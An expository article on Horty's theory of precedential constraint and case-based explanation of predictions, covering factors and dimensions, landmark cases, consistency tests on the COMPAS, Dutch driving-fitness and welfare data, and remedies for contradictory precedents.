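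Researchers on legal precedent dealt with this by giving every feature a direction. HYPO, the program for trade secret disputes, described cases by dimensions, along which a case becomes stronger for one side and weaker for the other. For example, a company that told its secret to ten outsiders has a weaker claim than one that told two. CATO, a later program used for teaching, replaced dimensions with factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists CATO's 13 factors for the plaintiff, such as the defendant having bribed an employee, and its 13 for the defendant, such as the product being easy to reverse-engineer.

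In CATO, the absence of a factor is generally not a reason to find for the other side. The one exception is security measures. A company that took good measures to protect its secret gets a factor in its favour, one that took none gets a factor against it, and one that took inadequate measures gets neither.

HYPO and CATO used these directions to generate arguments for and against following a precedent. The philosopher John Horty then asked when precedents leave a court no choice. He answered with the theory of precedential constraint, which used factors in its 2011 version. His *Reasoning with dimensions and magnitudes* (2019) extended the theory to dimensions.

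### Forced and allowed outcomes

The theory needs only a few definitions, given here in the notation of van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*. There are two possible outcomes, 1 and 0. A dimension is a set of values with an order ⪯, where v ⪯ w means that w favours outcome 1 at least as strongly as v does. For outcome 0 the same order runs backwards. A fact situation F gives one value, F(d), for every dimension d. For an outcome s and two fact situations F and G,

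G ⪯ₛ F if and only if G(d) ⪯ₛ F(d) for every dimension d

F is at least as strong as G for outcome s if F favours s at least as much as G does on every dimension. If so, and the case base contains G with outcome s, the case base forces outcome s for F. An outcome is allowed if the case base does not force the opposite one, because deciding for it would not contradict any precedent.

Suppose an assessor has to judge whether defendants have a high risk of reoffending (outcome 1) or a low one (outcome 0). Youth and prior offences both favour a judgement of high risk. The assessor has already judged a 30-year-old with five prior offences to be high-risk. The next defendant is a 24-year-old with ten. He is younger and has more prior offences, so the precedent forces the same judgement.

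If the 24-year-old had four prior offences instead of ten, he would still be younger than the person in the precedent but would have one offence fewer. The precedent would then leave the assessor free to choose either outcome, because the theory has no weights for comparing six years of youth with one offence. Without weights, the theory often gives no answer, but two people who disagree completely about how much each feature matters can still agree on every forced outcome, provided they agree on the directions.

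A precedent can force an outcome in a new case without being similar to it. The case of the 30-year-old with five offences forces a high-risk judgement for an 18-year-old with forty, who is very different, but not for a 31-year-old with five, who is almost identical. Under the theory, Claire's accident doesn't force an outcome for Sarah, the driver who failed to qualify for the cheapest insurance, because some differences between the two drivers support the same outcome for Sarah and others count against it.

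Van Woerkom and colleagues illustrate the theory with six invented precedents. The last column follows from the definitions.

| Age | Prior offences | Judgement | Does another case force this judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | Low risk | No |
| 35 | 5 | Low risk | No |
| 45 | 4 | Low risk | Yes, the 35-year-old with 5 |
| 30 | 2 | High risk | No |
| 35 | 7 | High risk | Yes, the 40-year-old with 3 |
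| 40 | 3 | High risk | No |

A new defendant aged 45 with seven prior offences is older than anyone in the high-risk group and has more offences than anyone in the low-risk group, so the precedents force neither outcome. Adding precedents cannot remove all such gaps if ages and offences have no upper limit, because a new defendant could always be older than every high-risk precedent and have more offences than every low-risk one. A nearest-neighbour classifier would still assign an outcome to such a person.

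The table also contains a contradiction. The 40-year-old with three offences was judged high-risk, but the 35-year-old with five was judged low-risk despite being younger and having more offences. The case base therefore compels both outcomes for a 37-year-old with four offences, so the assessor can't use it to decide. Records of actual reoffending contain far more of these conflicts.

### Landmark cases

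A case is a landmark if no other case forces its outcome. The table has four landmarks, the rows with "No" in the last column. The other two rows force no outcomes that the landmarks don't already force. For example, the 45-year-old forces a low-risk judgement only for people who are at least 45 and have at most four offences, and the 35-year-old with five offences already forces low risk for all of them.

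Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that, in general, the landmarks in a case base force every outcome that the whole case base forces. Duplicates need to be removed first, since two identical cases force each other and neither would count as a landmark. This result could make checking a system much easier, because an auditor could learn what thousands of past cases compel by reading only the landmarks. It also means that a strange decision can have a large effect. If an assessor judges a 70-year-old with no prior offences to be high-risk, that case will probably be a landmark, and it forces a high-risk judgement for everyone aged 70 or under.

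Under this model, adding a case can force new outcomes but never removes an outcome that earlier cases already force. An assessor who regrets the decision about the 70-year-old cannot undo its effect by adding sensible decisions, however many. The assessor can only remove or correct the original case.

### The result model and the reason model

So far, a precedent has consisted of facts and an outcome. Horty calls this the result model. Judges usually also give a reason for the outcome, and his reason model takes that reason into account.

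*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a trade secrets example. In the precedent, the defendant had obtained the secret by deceiving the plaintiff, who had taken security measures. In the defendant's favor, the information could be obtained elsewhere, and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The plaintiff won, and the judge gave the deception as the reason.

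In the result model, the precedent shows only that deception and security measures together outweigh the defendant's two factors. A later plaintiff with both of these plaintiff's factors must win, as long as the defendant has no new ones. In the reason model, the precedent shows that deception alone outweighs the defendant's two factors. Under this model, any set of plaintiff's factors that includes the stated reason ranks above any set made up only of defendant's factors from the precedent, and later decisions must not reverse this ranking.

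| New dispute: factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, security measures | Obtainable elsewhere | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
| Deception | Obtainable elsewhere | Open | Plaintiff must win |
| Deception | Obtainable elsewhere, disclosed to outsiders, easy to reverse-engineer | Open | Open |

The middle row has the same structure as one of Horty's examples. The new plaintiff took no security measures, so the result model leaves the dispute open. In the reason model, a court that found for the defendant would have to rank "obtainable elsewhere" above deception, reversing the ranking set by the precedent. In the last row, the court may find for the defendant, but only if it relies on the ease of reverse-engineering, which was not a factor in the precedent. Lawyers call this distinguishing the earlier case.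 According to Horty (2025), a book-length treatment of the theory, common law characteristically binds later courts to earlier decisions but leaves them free to deal with new situations creatively.

The difference matters in real disputes. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), an Alabama court considered whether the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade could be a trade secret. In Bench-Capon's analysis, Mason's security measures and the product's uniqueness favored trade secret status, while the ease of duplicating the recipe counted against it. Mason won. Under the result model, a later company with good security but an ordinary product cannot rely on the case, because it lacks one of Mason's factors. But the court did not mention uniqueness when it discussed duplication. Bench-Capon therefore reads the decision, under the reason model, as ranking security measures alone above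 ease of duplication, which would help the later company. He adds that real courts may not respect this formal notion of constraint.

Explanations of machine predictions usually have to use the result model. Training data record a borrower's circumstances and whether the borrower repaid, but not the reason for the outcome. A system that presents a row of training data as a precedent can therefore compare only whole situations. If a new applicant is even slightly weaker than the past borrower on one feature, the system cannot dismiss that feature as irrelevant to the earlier outcome.

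Stated reasons also lose their effect when features have many values. Suppose the assessor judged the 30-year-old with five offences to be high-risk because of "three or more prior offences". The new defendant is also 30 and has four. Although the stated reason applies, a later assessor can choose low risk because the new defendant has "at most four prior offences". This was not true of the earlier defendant, so the choice does not contradict the earlier decision. Horty showed that any dimension on which the new case is weaker than the precedent supplies such a reason for the opposite outcome, so with dimensions the two models force exactly the same outcomes.

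Horty suggests two ways to restore the difference. The first is to forbid a later decision-maker from countering a stated reason with another reason on the same dimension. In the example, the assessor would then need a reason other than the number of offences. Both defendants are 30, so age doesn't provide one, and the assessor would have to decide on high risk. The second is to accept only certain kinds of reasons, such as those based on thresholds with some recognised significance.

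Bench-Capon and Atkinson consider all this an unnecessary complication. They would use dimensions only to organise the facts, before any precedent applies. Someone first decides whether four offences are enough for a factor such as "many prior offences", and precedents are then applied using only factors. This keeps the theory of precedent simple, but moves much of the difficulty to deciding where "many" begins.

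Another dispute concerns intermediate conclusions. Bribery and deception are both improper ways of obtaining a secret, but if they are separate factors, a precedent about deception cannot force an outcome in a case about bribery. Hierarchical models allow several steps of inference, so a program can first conclude that the defendant used improper means and then compare the cases on that basis. Bench-Capon has objected that different facts may establish the same intermediate conclusion with different strengths. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) reply to this and other criticisms in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*. The same question would arise in medicine, where two patients may both count as "at high cardiac risk", one much more clearly than the other.

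### When some facts are missing

The definitions assume that every fact about the new case is known. HYPO's designers already saw that lawyers preparing for trial cannot assume this, and proposed varying the facts of a case to find which ones to ask the client about. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023) turn this idea into a procedure in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*. The Dutch national police use a simplified version of their system to help analysts identify untrustworthy web shops.

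The worked example has three past decisions. A trustmark and a page of terms and conditions count in a shop's favour. Complaints and a fake payment option count against it. A fake payment option is a safe payment method that the shop advertises but that doesn't work.

| Past shop | Trustmark | Terms page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 | Trustworthy |
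| B | No | No | Yes | 5 | Untrustworthy |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Untrustworthy |

A new shop has no trustmark and six complaints. The software has found no terms page but may have missed one, and nobody has tested the payment options. The missing facts can be filled in four ways, which Odekerken and colleagues call completions. If the shop has a fake payment option, shop C forces a decision of "untrustworthy" whether or not there is a terms page. If it has no fake payment option, none of the past shops forces a decision. The analyst should therefore try to pay, and need not search for the terms page. If the payment option turns out to be fake, the case is stable, meaning every remaining completion has the same result.

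Checking every completion quickly becomes impractical, since six unknown features with six possible values each have 46,656 completions. But if the possible values of each feature have a single best and a single worst, two completions are enough. To find out whether a shop is certain to be untrustworthy, the program fills every gap with the value most favourable to the shop. If the precedents still force "untrustworthy", the missing values cannot change the outcome. To find out whether the shop is certain to be trustworthy, the program uses the least favourable values.

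The same method would suit a doctor deciding whether to order another test, or a lender deciding whether to ask for another document. However, its results are only as good as the precedents. Shop A was judged trustworthy despite a fake payment option and ten complaints, so this precedent forces the same decision for any shop with a trustmark, a terms page and at most ten complaints. For such a shop, the program would report that the payment option does not need testing.

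Analysts need some control over the case base. When the precedents do not compel an outcome, an analyst can decide either way and add the decision as a new precedent. An analyst who disagrees with a compelled outcome cannot simply add the opposite decision, because it would contradict the existing precedents. The analyst can instead leave the new case out, remove the precedents that conflict with it, or correct the recorded facts of the old cases or the new one.

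Facts may also be missing from the precedents. Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases*, treat a decision made without knowing a fact as holding for every possible value of that fact. This seems reasonable if the decision-maker knew that the fact was missing and decided anyway. It is much riskier if the decision-maker saw the value but a clerk forgot to enter it in the database.

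### Where the directions come from

A forced outcome is only as reliable as the directions assigned to the features. Experts can sometimes supply these directions. For example, criminologists say that people "age out of crime", which supports treating youth as a sign of higher risk. When no expert is available, a program can estimate the directions from the data.

The simplest way to find which outcome higher values of a feature favour is to calculate the feature's correlation with the outcome. If the correlation is positive, higher values favour outcome 1, and if it is negative, lower values do. But this considers each feature separately. For example, if people with high incomes in a lender's records also tend to have more loans, borrowers with many loans may default less often overall, even though each additional loan makes default more likely among people with the same income. Correlation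 would then get the direction for loans wrong. Logistic regression could get it right because it estimates the effects of all the features together.

Van Woerkom and colleagues prefer logistic regression, partly because it worked better in their tests. On data about 7,010 customers of a fictional telephone company, it raised consistency, the share of cases whose outcome no other case contradicts, from 59.2% to 95.6%. But the number of landmarks also rose, from 1,259 to 6,009. Together, these figures imply that for about 5,700 of the customers, the other cases forced no outcome. The gain in consistency is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because cases that force so few outcomes will rarely contradict each other.

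Features without a natural order, such as race, are harder still. The program can treat each category as a separate yes-or-no feature and rank the categories by their correlation with the outcome. In the COMPAS data, this puts Caucasian defendants last, as the least likely to reoffend, and Asian defendants a little over halfway up. Ranking the categories by the proportion who actually reoffended swaps these two groups, with Asian defendants last, at 28%, and Caucasian defendants a little over halfway up, at 40%.

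This happens because the groups differ greatly in size. Asian defendants make up 0.4% of the data and Caucasian defendants 34%. A feature that very few people have can correlate only weakly with reoffending. If exactly half of all defendants reoffended, the correlation could reach at most about 0.06 in either direction for a group of 0.4%, compared with about 0.72 for a group of 34%. The small group's correlation therefore stays close to zero, which puts the group near the middle of the ranking however many of its members reoffend.

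The choice of ranking would change which predictions precedents force, even with the defendants' records unchanged. Under the correlation ranking, a Caucasian defendant who reoffended forces the same prediction for an otherwise identical Asian defendant, but not the reverse. Under the ranking by proportions, an Asian defendant who reoffended forces the prediction for the Caucasian one.

Van Woerkom and colleagues suggest that if the purpose is to explain an opaque model, it might be better to take the directions from the model itself. This would make the explanation more faithful to the model, but if the model has learned that more prior offences mean lower risk, the explanation will reproduce the mistake. An auditor would need to compare the model's directions with an expert's.

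### Features with no single direction

Some features have no single correct direction for a method to find. Van Woerkom and colleagues tested the theory on invented records of a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be less than 50 units of distance away if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 away if the spouse is an out-patient, so a greater distance helps some applicants and hurts others. The correlation between distance and receiving the benefit was 0.001, and the logistic regression coefficient was −0.01. Both are practically zero, but their signs differ, so the two methods ordered the feature in opposite directions, essentially by chance.

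In a version with only four features (age, sex, type of patient and distance), one refused applicant forced a refusal for every applicant who was entitled to the benefit. This person must have ranked at least as high as all of them on every feature, including age, so the refusal can only have come from the combination of patient type and distance. The theory cannot represent that combination because it orders each feature separately.

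Van Woerkom and colleagues then removed distance, patient type and sex from the full data and rewrote the eligibility rule to match. Consistency rose to 100%. They had treated sex as a feature without a direction because it only determined the pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Removing it was probably unnecessary, because under that rule a woman never does worse than an otherwise identical man, so the order "being a woman favours the benefit" would have held in every case.

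Features can also interact. Van Woerkom and colleagues quote an example by Prakken and Sartor in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together might be a reason to go. If someone stayed at home on a hot, dry day, the theory would require the same decision on a hot, rainy day.

An interaction between features makes the theory fail only when it reverses a feature's direction. In the IBM credit tutorial's rule, the risk score an applicant needs depends on the number of satisfactory accounts, so the two features interact. But a higher score or more accounts never hurts an applicant, so precedents that follow this rule will never contradict each other. Before using the theory on medical data, for example, a developer would need to ask whether a higher dose or a lower blood pressure is a good sign for some patients and a bad one for others.

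### Orders on sex and race

The direction assigned to a feature can be statistically correct and still be a poor basis for a precedent. In their analysis of the COMPAS data, van Woerkom and colleagues leave out race but include sex, ranking men as more likely to reoffend. The case of a woman who reoffended therefore forces the same prediction for a man of the same age with the same record, but the case of a man who reoffended forces no prediction for an otherwise identical woman. The ranking may be accurate as a summary of group averages, but giving it as a reason to a male defendant amounts to telling him that the case for predicting he will reoffend is stronger because he is a man.

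A designer can avoid this by leaving the feature out, so that men and women serve as precedents for each other on equal terms. Horty's theory also lets a designer keep the feature but leave its values unordered. Precedents then apply only within a group, so past cases about women constrain only predictions about women. This avoids ranking one group above another, but it divides the case base. If a designer did this with race in the COMPAS data, the 0.4% of defendants recorded as Asian would have hardly any precedents, so precedent would often not force an outcome for them.

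## Whether recorded outcomes behave like precedents

Horty's theory describes decision-makers who try to respect earlier decisions. The outcomes recorded in a prediction system's data may not result from any such effort. One can measure how well a set of records fits the theory by counting how many of them contradict each other.

*An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law* (Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, 2024) uses the example of deciding whether someone who went abroad has moved their tax residence. A longer stay and a larger share of income earned abroad both favour "yes". Suppose an official decided "yes" for a person who spent 12 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there, but "no" for another who spent 18 months abroad and earned the same share there. The second person had the stronger case for "yes", so each decision, treated as a precedent,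 requires the opposite outcome for the other person. The two records don't show which decision was the mistake.

Consistency is the share of cases that avoid such conflicts:

consistency = 1 − (number of cases for which another case forces the opposite outcome) / (number of all cases)

The two tax decisions have a consistency of 0%. The six invented risk judgements in the previous section have a consistency of 67%, because two of the six contradict each other.

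### Reoffending in the COMPAS data

In a study first presented in 2022 and extended in 2024, van Woerkom and colleagues measured the consistency of the COMPAS data. They removed incomplete and duplicate records, which left 5,873. They described each defendant by age, sex, prior offences, type of charge, days in jail and days in custody, and the outcome was whether the defendant reoffended within two years. Both logistic regression and simple correlation associated reoffending with being younger, being male, facing a felony charge, and having more prior offences or more days in detention.

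Only 473 of these, or 8%, were consistent. The figure was 13% for defendants who reoffended and under 3% for those who did not. Two of the 88 landmarks forced the outcomes of more people than any of the others.

| | Landmark who reoffended | Landmark who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 49 | 23 |
| Sex | Female | Male |
| Charge | Misdemeanour | Felony |
| Prior offences | 0 | 11 |
| Days in jail | 0 | 70 |
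| Days in custody | 0 | 70 |
| Forced outcome matches the record | 2,700 people | 2,271 people |
| Forced outcome contradicts the record | 2,296 people | 1,765 people |

Apart from her age, the woman has the lowest-risk value on every feature. The case for predicting reoffending is therefore at least as strong for everyone aged 49 or under as it was for her, so her record forces that prediction for all of them. The man's record forces the opposite prediction for anyone aged 23 or over who has at most 11 prior offences and at most 70 days in each kind of detention. Most defendants meet both sets of conditions, so the two records force contradictory predictions for them.

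These forced outcomes are almost worthless as predictions. Of the people covered by the woman's record, 54% reoffended, but so did 51% of all the defendants. A system could truthfully show a 30-year-old man that someone with a much better record than his had reoffended. If it predicted on that basis that he would too, the prediction would be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

### How far one record can move the figure

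Together, the two landmarks contradict 4,061 records. Even if the data contained no other conflicts, these two people would bring consistency down to 31%.

In principle, adding two records can reduce a perfectly consistent case base to almost 0% consistency. A person with the lowest-risk value on every feature who reoffended conflicts with everyone who did not reoffend. A person with the highest-risk value on every feature who did not reoffend conflicts with everyone who did. A very low consistency figure may therefore result from either thousands of real conflicts or two typing errors.

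A moderate consistency figure can also be misleading. In the four-feature version of the invented welfare data, one refused applicant contradicted everyone entitled to the benefit. About two-thirds of all cases were still consistent, but these included 86.4% of the people not entitled to the benefit and none of those entitled to it.

It would also help to report the fewest records that would have to be deleted to remove every contradiction. Standard matching algorithms can find this number efficiently because conflicts only arise between cases with opposite outcomes. The number is two in the extreme example above, but it must be much larger in the COMPAS data. When van Woerkom and colleagues kept only age and prior offences, 1,342 distinct records remained, of which 4.2% were consistent. These records covered just 907 combinations of age and prior offences, so 435 combinations must have occurred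 with both outcomes, and at least 435 records would have to be deleted. Outliers explain why consistency is as low as 4.2%, but the data would contain many conflicts even without them.

### Replacing the outcomes with a rule

Van Woerkom and colleagues then replaced the outcomes in this two-feature version with the predictions of a simple rule that another research group had extracted from the COMPAS data. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Consistency rose to 100%, and six landmarks were enough to force every outcome that the 907 remaining cases forced.

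| Age | Prior offences | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | Will reoffend |
| 23 | 2 | Will reoffend |
| 68 | 4 | Will reoffend |
| 75 | 5 | Will reoffend |
| 21 | 1 | Will not reoffend |
| 24 | 3 | Will not reoffend |

The last two landmarks force "will not reoffend" for exactly the people for whom the rule predicts it. The other landmarks miss only some older people with long records, such as an 80-year-old with five prior offences. The researchers covered these people by treating everyone aged 100 or over as the same age and adding one such person with four prior offences.

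The experiment is presented as a test of whether risk judgements, unlike reoffending itself, follow precedent. But the result was certain in advance, because under this rule being younger or having more prior offences never changes a prediction from reoffending to not reoffending. The experiment shows that a sensible rule produces consistent cases, but it can't show whether human assessors do.

Consistency requires only that a stronger case never gets the weaker outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues describe it as the degree to which a straight line could separate the two outcomes, but this rule is consistent and no straight line can separate its outcomes. For a line to put the 20-year-old with no offences and the 21-year-old with one on the correct sides, an offence would have to count for less than one year of age. For the 24-year-old with three offences and the 68-year-old with four, it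 would have to count for more than 44 years.

The 2024 version of the study added further data sets. The figures below use directions from logistic regression.

| Data | Cases | Landmarks | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| University admission | 500 | 90 | 91.2% |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 8,124 | 23 | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 18 | 98.6% |
| Welfare benefit, all features | 99,988 | 462 | 48.5% |
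| COMPAS, six features | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |
| COMPAS, age and prior offences | 1,342 | 12 | 4.2% |

The first four data sets are at least partly artificial. The tort data, for example, contain every combination of ten yes-or-no facts, and a formula determines whether the person who caused the damage must pay for it. The small shortfall from 100% almost certainly comes from one fact, the breach of a statutory duty. In the formula, a breach can create liability, but it rules liability out if the statute was not meant to prevent that kind of damage. This fact therefore does not always favour the same outcome, even though the formula represents actual law.

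### Decisions and events

Van Woerkom and colleagues attribute the poor result for reoffending to the kind of outcome involved. If an elderly woman with no prior offences reoffends, later defendants will not follow her example. But an assessor who rates her as high-risk is making a decision, and can be expected to rate people with worse records as high-risk too.

The distinction is sound, but measuring consistency doesn't reveal it, because events can look like precedents when the records contain nearly everything that matters. Nobody decides whether a mushroom is poisonous, yet the mushroom data were fully consistent. The recorded features, such as smell and colour, are nearly enough to tell whether a mushroom is poisonous. The program also chose the order of each feature's values to fit the same data, which helped make the data consistent.

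Whether recorded outcomes are decisions or events determines what a contradiction between similar cases means. When similar cases led to different decisions, someone may have made a mistake, relied on an unrecorded fact or changed policy, and it is fair to ask which. Similar cases can also end in different events without anyone having done anything wrong, since the records may leave out a cause or chance may have played a part.

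In medicine, a biopsy result is an event, so earlier patients' results can't bind it as precedents. A radiologist's rating of the same lump is a decision, and a colleague could reasonably ask why the radiologist called one lump suspicious and a larger, more irregular one harmless. The answer might improve the radiologist's practice, but a biopsy would still determine whether each lump was cancer.

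A bank that approved a weaker applicant owes a stronger one an approval or an explanation. The weaker applicant's repayment sets no such precedent, and is only modest evidence that the stronger applicant will repay too.

A criminal sentence is the clearest example of a decision that can follow precedent, though what the offender does after release is an event rather than a decision. Because sentences vary in length, earlier cases can set limits on a new sentence rather than settle a yes-or-no question. The sentence in a less serious case can serve as a minimum, and the sentence in a more serious case as a maximum.

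### Testing the COMPAS scores

The COMPAS data also contain the COMPAS program's own outputs, which are decisions in the relevant sense because a program can treat a stronger case at least as severely as a weaker one. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) tests these outputs against upper and lower limits set by other cases. In its example, a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence has a risk score of 5 out of 10, and a 20-year-old man with four has a score of 8. A 25-year-old woman with two prior offences should then score between 5 and 8.

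The scores for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court were between 0% and 14% consistent, depending on their format and on how the researchers chose the directions. In their original, unrounded format, with directions chosen by hand, all three were 0% consistent. This is surprising because the company behind COMPAS says that it uses regression models. Wijnand van Woerkom (2025), in a doctoral thesis also titled *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, proved that any model that adds up weighted features and then applies a function that only rises or only falls gives fully consistent results if the directions are right. If one person is at least as strong as another on every feature, every term in the sum is at least as large, so the total is too.

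The most likely explanation is that the published records lack some of the program's inputs. Suppose the 25-year-old woman scored 4, below the minimum that the 30-year-old's case sets. Both scores could be right if the 30-year-old had a serious drug problem and the 25-year-old a milder one. COMPAS uses information on drug problems, but the public data don't include it. Low consistency therefore doesn't prove that decisions were arbitrary, since the missing information may explain the apparent contradictions.

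The program also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on its own risk scores, which the data do include. Consistency was 84% with the original scores as inputs and 100% with decile scores, which rank each defendant from 1 to 10 against a reference group. This increase should have been impossible, because coarser inputs make more cases comparable, which can create contradictions but never remove them.

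The cause was the conversion of original scores into deciles. One man with an original score of 0.11 for general reoffending was in decile 8, while another with a higher score of 0.14 was in decile 7. In 2024 van Woerkom and colleagues described this as an error in the data. In the 2025 thesis, van Woerkom instead attributed it to the use of several reference groups and reconstructed at least three, some of them more than 99.5% male. Many studies that compare decile scores across all defendants are therefore comparing numbers on different scales. The consistency test worked well for finding this problem, even though it had shown that records of reoffending make poor precedents.

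### Fitness to drive in the Netherlands

Human decisions provide a more direct test. The Dutch Central Office of Driving Certification decides whether applicants are healthy enough to drive. It often does so automatically, using clear rules, and medical experts decide the other cases. The office is reluctant to use machine learning because the technology lacks transparency, so Nouwens and colleagues tried case-based methods on 30,584 past cases.

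The records list health problems and their severity. Some entries are numbers, such as eyesight from 0 to 3, and others are dates, such as when a diabetic last had low blood sugar. An empty field means the applicant doesn't have the problem, so the researchers filled it with the value most favourable to driving. They estimated the directions by correlation, and an expert from the office corrected those that looked wrong. Many records also contained free-text notes, which have no natural order. Precedent could apply to the remaining 15,843 cases, which were described by 123 dimensions. Of these cases, 8,642 (54.5%) were consistent.

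This is far above the 8% for reoffending, but it doesn't establish that decisions follow precedent while events do not, because consistency also depends on the number of dimensions and the size of the case base. Each additional dimension makes it harder for one case to be at least as strong as another on all of them, which leaves fewer opportunities for contradiction. Nouwens and colleagues suggest that larger case bases tend to be less consistent. Nearly half of the decisions conflicted with at least one other, although a few unusual decisions could account for much of this.

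The researchers then compared four ways of predicting the experts' decisions. The first copied the decision in the most similar past case. Its similarity measure ignores directions and gives each feature a difference between 0 and 1. A problem that only one of the two applicants has counts as 1, two different text notes count as 0.75, and two numbers a and b count as |a − b| / |a + b|, so eyesight of 0.5 and 1.0 differ by a third. The second used the forced outcome if precedents forced exactly one, and the similarity measure otherwise. The other two also used forced outcomes, but otherwise one always predicted "fit" and the other always predicted "unfit". The test covered 3,730 applicants whom the office had found fit and 3,900 whom it had found unfit.

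| Model | Accuracy | Unfit applicants passed as fit | Fit applicants judged unfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 91.8% | 387 | 239 |
| Precedent, then similarity | 91.2% | 360 | 309 |
| Precedent, then "fit" | 69.6% | 2,186 | 132 |
| Precedent, then "unfit" | 63.9% | 52 | 2,702 |

In the paper's results table, similarity alone was slightly more accurate than the combined model, by 43 cases, although the combined model was the most accurate according to the abstract. The combined model passed fewer unfit drivers, which may matter more to road safety than overall accuracy, but it also rejected more fit ones.

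The combined model fell behind on the applicants for whom precedents forced a single outcome. There were 2,926 of them, and the forced outcome matched the office's decision for 2,742, or 93.7%. The published counts imply that the most similar case gave the right answer for about 2,785 of the same applicants, or 95.2%, since the two models treat everyone else alike. An outcome that a precedent supposedly compelled was therefore slightly less reliable than one copied from the most similar case. Nouwens and colleagues trace many of the errors to contradictions in the case base, and the office's experts traced some others to wrong directions.

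### When it is good to agree with past decisions

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the office. They don't show whether the applicants could drive safely. Nouwens and colleagues argue that such agreement is a sign of a reasonable system only under three assumptions:

1. The system has the same knowledge as the human decision-maker, and this is all the relevant knowledge and nothing else.
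2. The system reasons in the same way as the human, and this way of reasoning is sound.
3. Different human decision-makers decide in the same way.

If these assumptions hold, the software can reproduce good decisions without forgetting a relevant case or reasoning incorrectly. The researchers acknowledge that the assumptions do not hold completely. They believe the contradictions confirm that experts differ, and the wrong directions show that the software's knowledge was flawed. An expert may also notice something during an examination that is never recorded in the file.

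Where the assumptions fail, high agreement with past decisions can be a fault. If the office has been too strict for years with people who have a particular heart condition, the model that best predicts its decisions will be too strict as well, and there will be plenty of past cases to support its predictions. To discover this, the office would need data on outcomes such as accidents, and it would have little for people it never allowed to drive.

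Nouwens and colleagues conclude that fully automatic decisions are not feasible, but a tool to support experts might be. In informal discussions, staff particularly valued its ability to show them possible inconsistencies and changes in their decisions over time. The similarity model can't do this because, without directions, it cannot tell when a healthier applicant got a worse result. The less accurate method may therefore be more useful for checking the office's own work.

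### What to do about contradictory precedents

If precedents force both outcomes for the same case, a system can cite a past case for whichever outcome it predicts. Before changing the case base, its owner should check for missing features and features assigned the wrong direction, since correcting these can remove a contradiction without discarding a case.

If the conflict remains, the simplest remedy is to remove cases. Nouwens and colleagues say the driving office will have to determine which ones. An expert could first review the landmarks that contradict the most others, instead of starting with all 7,201 inconsistent decisions. This still takes time, and the expert needs a reason from outside the records to prefer one decision to another. A program could instead delete the fewest cases needed to remove the conflict. But if the office had wrongly refused a group of drivers for years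 and one expert then got it right, the program would delete the correct decision.

Removing cases is worse when their outcomes are events. The 49-year-old woman in the COMPAS data did reoffend, assuming the record is accurate. Deleting her case would make the remaining precedents more consistent, but it would also make reoffending look more predictable than it is.

As another remedy, courts give some precedents more authority than others. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) formalises this using the rank of each court and the date of each decision. In its example, based on the courts of England and Wales, three precedents apply to a dispute before the High Court. The Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal have each found for the plaintiff, and the Court of Appeal has also found for the defendant. The High Court must follow the defendant's precedent, even though the plaintiff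 has two, one of them from the highest court, because neither of those two still binds it. The Supreme Court later overruled its own decision, and the Court of Appeal then found for the plaintiff in ignorance of that change.

This method still lets a single ruling be decisive, but it requires a record of who made each decision, when, and whether a later one overruled it. It can't always settle a conflict between decisions of equal rank from the same period. A driving office could record these details and favour recent decisions or those of senior experts, though neither is guaranteed to be medically right. The method makes no sense for events, since one defendant's reoffending has no authority over another's.

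The third remedy is to keep every case and tolerate some disagreement. The combined Dutch model does this by using similarity to decide when precedents force both outcomes. A stricter version could let a precedent force an outcome only if, say, 80% of the recorded cases it covers had that outcome. The two most influential COMPAS landmarks, at 54% and 56%, would then no longer force an outcome. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and a precedent that needs the support of other cases can't force an outcome by itself. In law this would be a serious loss, because lower courts could weaken a binding ruling by ignoring it often enough. Much less is lost in predicting reoffending or loan default, because one person's outcome is only weak evidence about another's.

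## Arguing for and against a precedent

The two most influential COMPAS landmarks force opposite predictions for most defendants, so a system that cites only one of them can make either prediction look reasonable. Showing a defendant both would be more honest, but would give him no way to choose between them.

Argument-based programs try to make that choice. They treat past cases as arguments, work out which ones attack which others, and calculate which survive.

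### Which arguments survive

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a very simple model of a debate, called an abstract argumentation framework. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. What the arguments say plays no part in the calculation. Suppose a lender's staff disagree about an applicant:

- A: Refuse the loan, because a similar applicant defaulted.
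- B: That applicant defaulted after losing a job, and this one has a permanent post.
- C: This applicant's employer is closing in the spring.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the staff should accept it. C defeats B, and with B out of the way, A stands again. Together, A and C are the grounded extension, which is the most cautious solution because it accepts only what the attacks leave no reason to doubt. In general, a program builds it in rounds:

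G₀ = the arguments that nothing attacks

Gᵢ₊₁ = the arguments that Gᵢ defends

A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. In the example, G₀ contains only C, G₁ contains A and C, and later rounds add no more arguments.

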